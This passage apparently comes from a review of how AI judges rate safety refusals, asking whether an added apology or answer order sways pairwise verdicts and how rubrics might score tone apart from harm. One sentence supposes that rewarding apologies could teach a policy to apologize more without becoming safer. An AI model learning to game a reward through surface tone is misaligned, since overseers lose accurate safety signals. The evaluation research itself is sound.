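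These models were giving their own opinions on dilemmas, not judging other models' answers. There seems to be no published test of whether any correction removes a cue's effect when a judge must choose the more ethical of two answers. Related evidence gives little reason to assume that one would. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes earlier attempts to make models' decisions less sensitive to framing as only partly successful or limited to certain settings. Those attempts used instructions, step-by-step reasoning and changes to the models' internal states.

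### Two refusals with the same content

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to read a partner's private messages. One reply is "I can't help with that. If you're worried about your relationship, a counselor may be able to help." The other is identical but begins with "I'm sorry." Neither reply helps the user spy, so a judge that considers only that harm should rate them equally.

Suppose the judge adds 1.5 to a reply's log-odds of winning for the apology and 0.5 for coming first. The apologetic reply then wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. Swapping the order and averaging the log-odds removes the effect of order, but the apology still gives the reply an 82% chance of winning. Under the tie rule, a judge that always picks its more likely answer would choose the apologetic reply in both orders.

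If the rubric's only criterion is "gives no information that helps the user read the messages", both replies pass and tie. Adding "refuses politely" could make the apologetic reply win. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes "Brevity & politeness" in its rubric for refusing dangerous requests, so this addition is realistic.

If two refusals differ only in whether they apologize, a judge that checks only their content against a reference refusal should call a tie. If the judge also compares style, the winner depends on whether the reference contains an apology. The developer would have to decide on the tone before writing the reference.

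A judge that follows an instruction to ignore apologies should declare a tie between two refusals that differ only in an apology. If it penalizes apologies instead, the refusal without one wins. Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested a prompt that succeeded, but their results don't show which of these happens, because their judges labeled replies one at a time and never compared two refusals.

Labeling each reply separately as safe or unsafe may be the simplest solution here, since both replies are clearly safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant similarly suggest asking whether an answer contains a specific kind of harm instead of which answer is safer, but they didn't test this approach.

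There also seem to be no tests of whether reference answers, calibration or training on altered pairs reduce the effect of an apology on harm judgments. The closest result for training comes from Srivastava and colleagues, whose method, Crome, raised accuracy on RewardBench's safety category by up to 13% over competing methods, but this gain doesn't show that the judge ignores apologies.

### Is tone a bias or part of the harm?

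The case for treating tone as a bias is clearest when a reply contains dangerous information, because an apology doesn't make the information less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Rewarding apologies could also teach a policy to apologize more without making its answers safer.

The case for counting tone is stronger for refusals, because how a chatbot refuses affects the person who asked. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarizes research in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than refusals that gave information or suggested an alternative. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people viewed refusals less negatively when the chatbot explained them. But these studies are better evidence for explanations and alternatives than for apologies, since an explanation adds content.

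Some developers reward tone deliberately. OpenAI's rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) require a short apology in a firm refusal. When a user asks about suicide, the rules require an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state. The refusal scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) puts replies that moralize or scold in its worst category. A cold or scolding reply could harm a user in distress, and a judge that ignored tone completely would miss that harm.

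*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews evidence that people's moral judgments also change with emotional salience and with how an outcome is framed. A change in an AI judge's verdict is therefore not always a mistake. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that if two wordings can reasonably mean different things, different verdicts don't prove that the judge failed.

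One compromise is to score tone separately. *HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy, safety and security, has one set of criteria for facts and another for delivery. The rubrics by Li and colleagues also separate safety from usefulness. A developer can then decide how much credit to give a kind refusal without letting kindness make up for dangerous content.

Scoring delivery separately from safety works only if tone doesn't affect the safety score, but it could when a judge gives both scores in one call. To check, a researcher could add an apology to a set of replies and see whether the delivery score changes while the safety score stays the same. Neither HelpBench nor the study by Li and colleagues reports such a test.
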